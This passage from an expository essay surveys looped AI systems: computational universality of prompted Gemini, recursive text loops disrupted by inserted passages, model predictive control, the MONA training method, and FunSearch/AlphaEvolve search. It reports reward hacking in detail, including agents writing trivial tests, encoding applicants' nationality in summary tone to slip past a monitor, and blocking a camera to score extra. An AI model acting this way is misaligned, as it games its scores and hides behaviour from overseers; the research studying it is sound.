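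In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) avoid this limit by keeping a long string outside the window. The model reads from the front of the string, and the software adds the output to the back. This turns the model into a Lag system, a kind of computer Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system has a list of rules, each with a pattern and an output. At every step it finds the rule whose pattern matches the first few symbols of the string, adds that rule's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. If every rule copies the first symbol, the string CAT becomes ATC, then TCA, then CAT again.

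Such a rotating string can simulate any Turing machine, even when the window holds only two symbols. The string represents the machine's tape, closed into a ring. Each symbol records what is written in one cell, the machine's state if its head is at that cell, and a marker that helps move the head.

Moving left takes only 2n steps on a string of n symbols, because the rule reads two neighbouring symbols and rewrites the left one. To move right, the markers have to travel round the ring the other way. Schuurmans and colleagues use a fast marker and a slow one that advances once for each circuit of the fast one, like the second and minute hands of a clock. This takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps. On a string of 100 symbols, moving left takes 200 steps and moving right takes 980,400.

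Applying the method to a very small universal Turing machine, with 15 states and two tape symbols, produces a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Of these rules, 2,011 output one symbol and 16 output two. The 16 rules apply when the machine moves off the right end of the string and reaches the end marker. They output a blank cell followed by a new end marker, which makes the string one symbol longer.

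Those 16 rules, fewer than 1% of the total, can add a second symbol. Without them, every step deletes one symbol and adds one, so the string never changes length. The system can still do anything that a Turing machine can do within the space its input occupies. But a string of ten symbols has only 262^10, or about 1.5 × 10^24, possible contents, so the system must halt or begin to repeat itself within that many steps, and in principle someone could find out which by waiting. With the 16 rules, the string can grow without limit, the system is universal, and by Turing's theorem no program can predict in every case whether it will halt.

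Limiting each output to one symbol bounds the system's memory only because each step also deletes a symbol. In an ordinary chain of thought, the software deletes nothing, so the text grows by one token with each pass. The software could also remove the bound by adding a cell whenever the machine reached the end marker. The whole system would then be universal even if the model output only one symbol at a time. An inspector who knew only the maximum length of an output therefore could not tell whether the system's memory was bounded.

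### A general-purpose computer made from Gemini

Schuurmans and colleagues then tested whether an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in 2024, could apply the rules. They wrote each of the 262 symbols as a pair of tokens. The prompt contained the full set of rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. They set the model to always choose the most probable token and fixed its random seeds. After some experimentation, they found a single prompt that produced the correct output for all 2,027 rules. Since the computation never involves any other case, they conclude that the prompted model, run in this way, is a general-purpose computer.

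An exhaustive check of this kind is convincing if the model always gives the same response to the same input. But even rare errors would disrupt the computation. If one call in a million went wrong, only about 38% of moves to the right on a string of 100 symbols would be correct, and any useful program needs a huge number of moves.

It is also debatable how much the model contributes to the result. Schuurmans and colleagues describe the model as unaided, in contrast to earlier work that relied on external memory and separate software to interpret the model's output. But something still has to store the string, pick out the next two symbols, put the rules in front of them and add the output to the end of the string, all of which they count as part of decoding. Their proof also shows that the loop would compute the same things if Gemini were replaced by a table with 2,027 lines that looks up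 the next symbol from the three before it. The universality comes from applying suitable rules to a string that can grow, and the model's skill with language contributes nothing to it.

### What a model does when nobody scores the text

A proof that some transformer can carry out a computation is no evidence that a trained one will. Merrill and Sabharwal choose their transformer's weights by hand, and Gemini needed a prompt that spelled out every rule. There is no reason to expect Gemini to start simulating a Turing machine when it is repeatedly asked to continue a story. An experiment is needed to find out what it would do instead.

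Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran such loops with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The runner never scored a text or chose between two versions, unlike a loop that keeps only what a judge or a test suite approves. The loops differed in the instruction and in the rule for updating the text:

- **Append:** the model continues the text, and the software adds each continuation to the end.
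- **Replace:** the model paraphrases the text, or summarizes and negates it, and the result replaces the old text.
- **Dialog:** the model alternates between two roles, such as a curious user and a helpful assistant, and the software adds each labelled turn to a transcript.

In the standard set-up, the software kept only the last 12,000 characters. The append and replace loops ran for 40 steps, with 1,350 runs for each instruction. The user-and-assistant dialog had 450 runs. To compare texts, Kaplanski used a second model that converts passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar content. He then sorted the results into 12 clusters.

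Most of the loops settled, meaning they passed at least three of four tests, such as whether the loop kept returning to similar text more often than chance would explain. The continuing, paraphrasing and summarizing loops all passed, and they also narrowly passed a stricter version of the tests. Kaplanski describes the continuing loop as contracting, the paraphrasing loop as oscillating and the summarizing loop as collapsing into a narrow range of text. The user-and-assistant dialog was borderline. A second dialog, in which an explorer questioned an expert in more and more detail, did not pass, but it had only 25 runs.

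Outputs can settle without a goal or a score. The string of bits in the earlier example also settles, near 50 correct bits, when the runner carries it over without selection. The clusters reflect a text's subject and style, so they cannot show whether the text improved.

A loop can settle in different places on different runs. When Kaplanski ran the continuing loop twice from the same starting text without interfering, the two runs finished in different clusters 34.7% of the time. The runs differed only in the model's random choice of tokens.

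That figure is the baseline for the main experiment, which tested how easily outside text could divert the loop. Partway through a 30-step run, the software inserted a passage from a different run of the same loop, so that it looked as if it might belong. The experiment used 200 runs for each passage length.

| Inserted tokens | Ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run | Excess over the 34.7% baseline | Changed cluster at once and stayed in the new one |
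|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 points | 3.5% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 points | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 points | 13.0% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 points | 16.0% |

A few sentences are less able to take over a loop than the second column alone suggests. About half of the 67% would have happened anyway, and most of the rest was not a clean move to a new subject. With 400 inserted tokens, 69 of the 200 runs changed cluster immediately. Of these, 32 were still in the new cluster at the end, 13 had returned to the old one and 24 had moved to a third. Off-topic passages had no detectable effect on this loop.

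The last column depends heavily on how the clusters are drawn. At 400 tokens, the figure falls to 10% with four clusters instead of twelve and rises to 39.5% with another grouping method. The paper's summary gives about 36% for runs that changed cluster immediately and finished outside their original one, but the counts above give 56 out of 200, or 28%. The broad pattern holds despite these uncertainties, since the figure stays below half of the runs in every version.

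The replace loops at first seemed very easy to disrupt, since nearly every insertion changed the final cluster. This was mostly due to the update rule, which made the inserted passage the entire text for the next step. Kaplanski therefore tried showing the passage to the model for one step without saving it as the new text, and the share of insertions that changed the final cluster fell to between 12% and 32%.

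Memory also made a large difference to the continuing loop. When the software kept the full history instead of the last 12,000 characters, with the same model and instruction, about half of the runs permanently left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion, and 75–80% did after a 1,500-token insertion. According to Kaplanski, the inserted passage dropped out of the text within 10 to 15 steps with the shorter memory.

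These numbers come from one small model, with a partial repeat on another from the same company, GPT-4.1 nano, and the main experiment used only five families of starting text. Larger or newer models may settle in other places or resist insertions better. The effect of memory should hold more widely, because no model can respond to text that the software has removed. A single insertion is less likely to push a loop with a short memory off course, but it is also less likely to bring the loop back once it has drifted.

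## Finite plans recomputed after every step

Unlike Kaplanski's text loops, planners have a target. A common way to restrict a planner is to limit how many steps ahead it looks. Engineers have run such planners in loops for decades, which they call receding-horizon control or model predictive control, and have proved a good deal about how the loop differs from a single plan.

At each step, the controller measures the current state x(0) and looks for the actions u(0), …, u(H−1) that minimize

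l(x(0), u(0)) + l(x(1), u(1)) + … + l(x(H−1), u(H−1)) + F(x(H))

H is the horizon, and the model x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) predicts the later states. The running cost l applies to each step, and the terminal cost F applies to the state in which the plan ends. The controller carries out u(0), discards the rest of the plan, measures the state again and solves the same problem from there. A chess player who thinks three moves ahead, makes one move and thinks again does much the same thing.

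### Ten units with a three-step plan

Suppose a planner can move at most one unit per step along a straight line. It plans three steps ahead and chooses the plan that ends closest to a target ten units away, which is three moves towards the target. If the runner carries out this plan and stops, the planner ends up seven units short. If the runner asks for a new plan after every move, the planner reaches the target after ten steps, although no plan covered more than three.

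Replanning also corrects for disturbances. If a gust of wind pushes the planner back four units on the way, a fixed plan of ten moves doesn't adjust and finishes four units short. The three-step planner makes four extra moves and arrives after 14 steps. If another gust comes a year later, it returns to the target again, provided the runner is still calling it. It needs no memory, because the state carried between runs is its position in the world. Erasing the program's data between runs would therefore make no difference, but limiting it to n calls would keep it from moving more than n units.

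The loop can also achieve less than any of its plans. When the target is two units away, a three-step plan has one spare step, so "wait, move, move" ends as close as "move, move, wait". A planner that breaks such ties by waiting first will wait, replan, and wait again forever, even though every plan it makes reaches the target. The example therefore needs a rule that prefers the plan that arrives soonest. Penalizing distance from the target at every step has the same effect.

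### A wall in the way

The planner is now in a corridor, against a wall, and the target is 10 units east, on the other side of the wall. To get around the wall, the planner must go back 5 steps west to a doorway, then 15 steps east along a parallel corridor. It still scores a plan by how far east or west of the target the plan ends.

| Steps along the detour | Distance east or west of the target | Path remaining |
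|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 13 | 17 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

After three steps of the detour, the planner would be 13 units from the target. It would be only 10 units away if it stayed at the wall, so a three-step planner stays. Running it again doesn't help, because each run starts from the same place and produces the same answer. With a horizon of ten steps, the detour only ties with staying, so the planner needs a horizon of at least eleven to set off.

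Changing the score works just as well as lengthening the horizon. If the planner scores the end of a plan by the length of the remaining path, one step back gives 19 and staying gives 20, so a horizon of one is enough to take it all the way round. This score is a terminal value, an estimate of everything that follows the plan. The planner still looks only one step ahead, but someone first had to work out the remaining path from every position, which amounts to solving the whole problem.

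### How close a short horizon comes to an infinite one

Control theorists have worked out which terminal costs are good enough. The standard condition, which Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, cover in their survey of the field, is that in some region around the target there is always an action u that stays in the region and satisfies

F(f(x, u)) ≤ F(x) − l(x, u)

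In words, some action lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of that action. If each step costs 1, the length of the remaining path meets this condition everywhere, because a step along the route shortens it by 1. The east–west distance fails at the wall because no step there reduces it.

Grüne and Rantzer (2008), in *On the infinite horizon performance of receding horizon controllers*, derive a guarantee from this condition for any starting point whose plans end inside the region. Suppose the controller has just carried out the first step of a plan. It could keep the rest of that plan and add one action of the kind the condition provides. The extended plan costs no more than the unfinished part of the old one, so the best new plan can't cost more either. The planned cost therefore falls at every step by at least the amount just paid, and the total paid over an endless run is at most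 the cost of the first plan. If F overestimates the true remaining cost by no more than η, this gives

cost of the loop ≤ lowest possible cost + η

The horizon does not appear in the formula. When F is exact, η is zero, and a controller that plans one step ahead performs as well as one that plans infinitely far ahead.

A short horizon can also do well with no terminal cost at all. One of Grüne and Rantzer's examples is a system whose state doubles at every step unless the controller counteracts it: x(n+1) = 2x(n) + u(n), with a running cost of x² + u². Solving it exactly for short horizons gives these results:

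| Horizon | What happens to the state at each step | Total cost compared with the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles | Infinite |
| 2 | Stays the same | Infinite |
| 3 | Halves | 2.3% higher |
| 4 | Falls to 40% | 0.05% higher |

The controller does nothing when its horizon is one step, because acting carries an immediate penalty and the benefit comes a step later. With a horizon of three steps, it performs almost as well as a controller with unlimited foresight.

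Grüne and Rantzer's general theorem is far more cautious. It applies when the best cost over the horizon is never more than γ + 1 times the cost of the current step, and it limits the loop's excess cost, as a fraction of the optimum, to

γ^H / ((γ + 1)^(H−2) − γ^H)

provided the denominator is positive. For the doubling system they use γ = 8/3, and the theorem then guarantees a cost within 50% of the optimum at a horizon of 12, within 10% at 16 and within 1% at 23. They do not claim that these figures are tight, and the exact solution shows how loose they are. Anyone who relied on the theorem to judge how far-sighted a three-step controller could be would badly underestimate it.

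These results assume that the controller's model of the system is exact. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) gives a bound for linear systems whose model is learned from data. The bound depends jointly on the model's error, the terminal value's error and the horizon.

### Training with a horizon of one

Bengio and colleagues list a short horizon as one of the restrictions that can weaken an agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, builds a training method around this restriction. The method starts from reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for all later rewards, so the model can learn to take an action now that raises its reward several steps later. This is useful when the reward measures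 what the designers want, but otherwise the model may learn a reward hack, a way of scoring highly that the designers would reject if they understood it. A multi-step reward hack needs at least two steps that would not be enough separately.

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains each action on

immediate reward + approval

and ignores all later rewards. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It does the job of the terminal cost in a controller with a horizon of one. Farquhar and colleagues add a restriction that control engineers don't need, which is that the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

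The horizon here limits only the training. The trained model still acts for as many steps as the task lasts and may well plan ahead. MONA removes the training reward for multi-step hacks, but a model could still carry one out for some other reason.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward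 but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

The second setting used invented loan applications. The model first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The correct answer always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher than this, though a monitor that checked the summaries for references to nationality found almost nothing. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when the applicant was Welsh. When the experimenters swapped only the nationalities, its score dropped sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its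 score.

An accident during the research suggests that the monitor didn't cause the agent to hide nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the intended result is one box. The agent can earn two points by first blocking the camera's view with a box. Because the grid is simple enough to solve exactly, the team could vary the horizon from one step to the full 50. With good approval, a one-step agent pushed in only one box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With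 noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task properly, but some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for the hack. This safe range grew when blocking the camera took more boxes. Outside the laboratory, a designer would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they could not tell where the range ends.

### A follow-up and the price of approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzes the data that the DeepMind team released for agents trained with neural networks. By the end of training, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked and did as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original runs, so they are not a new replication.

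Heath's new contribution was to replace the ideal approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to a hack, and the reward was the difference between these estimates. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the intended thing in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most configurations were run only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is little evidence of safety. The classifiers also learned from examples of hacking, so this method requires someone who can recognize hacks, while MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when nobody can.

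Even a well-trained MONA agent is likely to miss good actions that its overseer wouldn't recognize as good. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An agent that learns only from its overseer's foresight would have had little chance of finding that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this limitation for future systems whose plans humans can't evaluate, but did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

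The loss need not be large. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from each new situation, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval reflects how well the best possible agent would do, MONA produces an optimal agent. This second result is the same as the control theorists' result for an exact terminal cost, written in different notation.

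### When the score restores the long horizon

The optimality proof doesn't rule out reward hacking, because the agent it describes is optimal for the measured reward, which in Camera Dropbox is highest when the agent blocks the camera. An overseer who calculated approval perfectly from that reward would approve of the first push towards the camera, and a one-step agent would learn the entire hack. The team avoided this by basing approval on an agent that had learned from a different reward, which gave a point for the first box and took one away for each further box. The zero hacking rate therefore depends on an overseer whose foresight already favoured the right behaviour. The two language-model settings are better evidence that the short horizon itself helps, because both methods received the same flawed scores there and only the ordinary agent learned to exploit them across steps.

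The danger grows as the approval comes to depend on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways for an overseer to arrive at it, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. Predict how the overseer would complete the task after this action.
2. Predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does.
3. Ask a better predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. Complete the task from that point, in a simulator or in reality, and score the result.
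5. Let the agent complete the task in a simulator and score the result.
6. Let the agent complete the task in reality and score the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested a version of the fourth method on the loan applications. A frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The summary's approval score depended on whether that decision was correct according to the data. The hack came back, even though the agent was still trained one step at a time. A gloomy summary of an English applicant led the frozen model to reject the loan, which matched the data, so the summary earned a high score. Asking a prediction market could fail in a similar way, because traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why.

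Two smaller problems remain when the approval doesn't depend on outcomes. The agent can still gain by making a single action look better to the overseer than it is. It can also come upon a long hack by accident, if the preparation happens to score well for some other reason. In the wall example, if a gust carried the three-step planner through the doorway and one step along the parallel corridor, it would complete the remaining 14 steps unaided, because each brings it closer to the target. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks that training actively searches for, which seems right for a single training run. They also show that a shorter horizon does not always mean a lower score, using a small decision problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent loses 91.

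Even when training optimizes each agent over only one step, repeatedly selecting agents by their results can favor longer strategies. Suppose a company trains 20 agents with MONA, puts each to work for a month, keeps the one that earns the most and trains the next 20 from it. No agent receives credit for a later reward, and no overseer looks at results before approving an action. But the company chooses based on a month of results, so it is more likely to keep an agent that has stumbled on a profitable long hack.

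## An unchanged model inside a scored search

A company that keeps its best-earning agents each month is optimizing by selection, no matter how it trains them. Google DeepMind has built research tools that rely on selection alone. A language model proposes short pieces of code, an evaluator program scores them, and the best ones go into later prompts. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed, so all the progress during a run is stored outside the model.

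### FunSearch and the cap set problem

The first of these tools was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One of its problems is to find the largest possible cap set, which is a collection of lists with no line. Each list has n digits, and each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if their digits in every position are either all the same or all different. The card game Set is the case n = 4. Each of its 81 cards corresponds to a list of four digits, and the largest group of cards without a line has 20 cards. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to n = 6.

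In FunSearch, the model writes only the function that assigns each list a priority. The researchers wrote the skeleton program, which builds a cap set by starting with an empty collection and repeatedly adding the highest-priority list that doesn't complete a line. The search starts from a function that gives every list the same priority. If ties go to the list that comes first in numerical order, the skeleton then collects exactly the lists made of 0s and 1s, which for n = 8 is 2^8 = 256 of the 6,561 lists.

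Each turn of the loop has five steps:

1. The software picks two stored functions, favouring high scores and short code.
2. It puts them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, labels them version 0 and version 1, and adds the empty heading of a version 2.
3. The model fills in version 2.
4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the lists in the resulting cap set. It throws away code that crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid.
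5. The software stores the new function with its score.

The store consists of separate groups called islands, which keep one early success from crowding out every other idea. Every four hours, the software empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each emptied island with the best function from a surviving one.

With around a million samples from the model, the search found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any known before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues obtained this result in only four of 140 runs.

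The researchers also improved a lower bound on the cap set capacity, the number C for which the size of the largest cap sets grows roughly like C^n. The bound rose from 2.2180 to 2.2202, which makes a difference of about 10% in size at n = 100. The best known upper bound is 2.756, so the true value is still very uncertain. People contributed to this result during the search as well as before it. The first evolved function raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read its code, they noticed that rotating the digits within certain groups of three left the result unchanged. They restricted the search to solutions with this symmetry and ran it again, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

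The same model and the same kind of loop also worked on bin packing, where a program has to place items of various sizes, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. On tests with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the rule evolved by the loop used 0.03% more. The evolved rule avoids leaving small gaps that no later item is likely to fill.

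### From short functions to whole programs

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to FunSearch that can change hundreds of lines of code instead of 10 or 20. Each prompt contains a parent program, other successful programs and their scores. The model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. The software applies the edits, runs the evaluator and stores the new program. The system used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The search typically needs thousands of samples, while FunSearch needed millions.

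| Part of the loop | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded part | One short function | One set of edits to a program |
| Runner | Software that requests and tests functions | Software that requests, applies and tests edits |
| Carried state | Stored functions and their scores | Stored programs, their scores and their outputs |
| Selection signal | The user's scoring function | One or more scoring functions from the user, sometimes with a model's ratings added |
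| What ends the search | The user, who can take the best function at any time | A computing budget |

The database holds everything that carries over from one call to the next, and the model receives only a prompt on each call. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, a guide for AlphaEvolve's customers, advises keeping the prompt below 200,000 tokens because longer prompts lead to worse edits. The database has no such practical limit, and an idea the model produced once can reappear in a prompt thousands of calls later.

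AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 matrix of blocks then gives 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method also works on blocks, unlike earlier methods that used fewer than 49 multiplications, so the saving grows with each level of blocks. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels, and 48^5 is about 10% less than 49^5.

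The model edited a program that searches numerically for multiplication methods, and that program, not the model, found the one with 48 multiplications. The successful version needed 15 successive changes. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each solution to whole or half numbers before checking it, because a numerical search can easily produce a solution that is only approximately right.

For many of the other mathematical problems, each evolved program had a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution so far. The next program then started from the best solution found, so the search continued beyond any single program's time limit. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 problems, matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

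Google also used an early version to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine that runs out of memory while its processors are idle wastes capacity. The evolved rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take and m is the share of its free memory. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal. If a job would take 25% of both on one machine, the score is −2.5. If it would take 10% of the processing capacity and 50% of the memory on another, the score is −5.8, and the job goes to the first machine.

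The search scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. After deployment, it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The rule could do only limited harm, since it ranks machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running the job.

Another search sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. The weights stay fixed during a search but change between generations of models, and results from one generation can make the next slightly faster to train.

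### What happens without the loop or the model

Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts of FunSearch one at a time and ran each version five times. Each run searched for a complete admissible set, a collection of 3,003 lists that mathematicians can use to build large cap sets.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier function in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
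| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the model always gets the original prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, another language model | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes to the code instead of a model | 0 of 5 |

These counts are too small to prove much. If two versions were equally good and had two successes between them in ten runs, both would come from the full system 22% of the time. The average size of the sets found is better evidence, and it fell most clearly when the evolution or the skeleton was removed. Novikov and colleagues ran similar tests on AlphaEvolve, with three runs for each version. Removing the evolution or replacing the pair of models with a single small one gave worse results for the same computing budget.

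In the version in the last row of the table, a simple program with no aims and no information about the task inserted, deleted and altered operations at random. Even after more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 lists of the complete set. The results were still better than the researchers had expected, which they attribute to the skeleton and the evolution. As in the example of the 100 bits, a loop can optimize even when the part that proposes changes has no objective.

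A language model makes the search far more efficient because its changes are more likely to be sensible. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think FunSearch's model makes little use of the problem's context, and regard it as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain a good idea. If someone reversed the sign of the bin-packing score, the same loop would favour wasteful rules, even if the model had no preference for waste. AlphaEvolve's prompt, by contrast, normally explains the task, and its model writes edits to suit that task. But this purpose comes from the prompt and lasts for one call.

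Writing a suitable objective can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often noticed what was missing from their specification only after seeing some results.

### The searches of 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May, covers a much wider range of uses. One search improved a neural network that plans the flow of power through an electricity grid, so that it finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. Another produced quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. A third reduced the data that Google's Spanner database writes for each request by 20%.

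Since July, any Google Cloud customer has been able to run such a search. *谷歌 AlphaEvolve 正式上线* (Zhong, 2026), an article in the Chinese trade press, reports that the price depends on the size of the task and the length of the search. The customer must therefore keep paying for the search to continue, but has no financial reason to stop it while it earns back what it costs.

Open-source versions of AlphaEvolve have also come close to its published results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat them on five of nine problems. Some newer systems, such as *ThetaEvolve* (2025), train the model during the search instead of keeping it fixed, so part of the progress is stored in the weights.

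The strongest recent results come from teams of agents. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026), teams of Gemini 4 agents redesigned well-known quantum algorithms. They cut the computation needed for a fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8 and its memory from 5,650 to 4,338 error-corrected qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. They also made arcsin, a routine that many other quantum algorithms use, 290 times faster. *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* (Faisal, 2026) explains that separate teams developed their own ideas and then exchanged results, partial progress and dead ends. The carried state therefore includes failures, whereas FunSearch discarded them.

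The agents also had to prove their circuits correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues had excluded theorem proving from the problems suited to FunSearch because they saw no way to score a partly finished proof. The quantum work partly avoids this difficulty because Lean can reject every incorrect circuit and the search can then rank the correct ones by the resources they use.

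### Where the searches level off

The set of solutions that an exact score covers limits how useful the score is. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model some of its earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors, and uses the scores only at the end. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for nine mathematical problems. The first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second did so on six.

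This seems to contradict the FunSearch tests, in which evolution was essential, and differs from the 100-bit example, where independent random strings did poorly. The likely explanation is that a modern model's proposals are much better than random ones and can contain a search of their own. Gideoni and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can write a complete program that calls a standard optimizer and tries thousands of solutions before returning one. The bounded output then does some of the repetition that the runner would otherwise do.

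Simple sampling isn't always enough. One of the nine problems asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593, but both simple methods reached only 438, and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert guidance, so this comparison can't show how much the evolution contributed.

Another problem is to find the lowest possible upper bound on a quantity. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three methods in the comparison also stopped at 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. This improvement was about 20 times as large as the one from searching harder within the old formulation. Gideoni and colleagues describe the open-endedness of current systems as "confined"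 because people still choose the space of possible solutions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a similar experience using AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. A good formulation or a hint about a theorem could determine whether the search improved a bound or got stuck.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four systems and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a typical run, the score rose in a few sudden jumps and was otherwise flat. The winning program was usually only six edits away from the starting program in mathematics, and four in programming contests. The other edits did not contribute to it. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this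 share grew during almost every run.

On mathematics problems, progress late in a run often amounted to adjusting numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using up to 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. On one geometry problem, the evolutionary search reached a score of 0.521, while tuning an earlier program produced a score of 0.886.

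These plateaus reflect the limits of the particular searches more than the limits of what is possible. A hundred iterations is very few compared with FunSearch's million samples, and the Gemini 4 teams found large improvements in algorithms that specialists had studied for years. Even in the stronger systems, the evaluator gives no credit for a solution it cannot run or score.

### Errors in the score

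A precise evaluator can also mislead. In the programming contests, each run selected programs by their public score, but the final ranking used private tests. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, meaning their public gains did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem, so overfitting depends on the search as well as on the test.

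Random error in the score causes a similar problem. Suppose 100 programs each answer half of all questions correctly, and the evaluator tests them on 90 questions. If the answers are independent, the top-scoring program will score about 63%, although it is no better than the rest. Gideoni and colleagues found this effect in searches for ways to combine several model calls on competition mathematics. All the automated methods selected arrangements that did worse on new questions than asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. Testing each arrangement more often reduces the error but takes more computation.

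### A judge that reads the earlier drafts

No exact score exists for the quality of an essay. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues used a language model as the judge and compared its scores with people's. They started with 23 personal essays students had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 gave advice and a score from 1 to 10, and another copy of the same model rewrote the essay.

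The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see:

| Rounds visible to the author | Rounds visible to the judge | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The judge's scores rose well above the human scores |
| 3 | 3 | The gap was larger still |
| 1 | 3 | No statistically significant gap |
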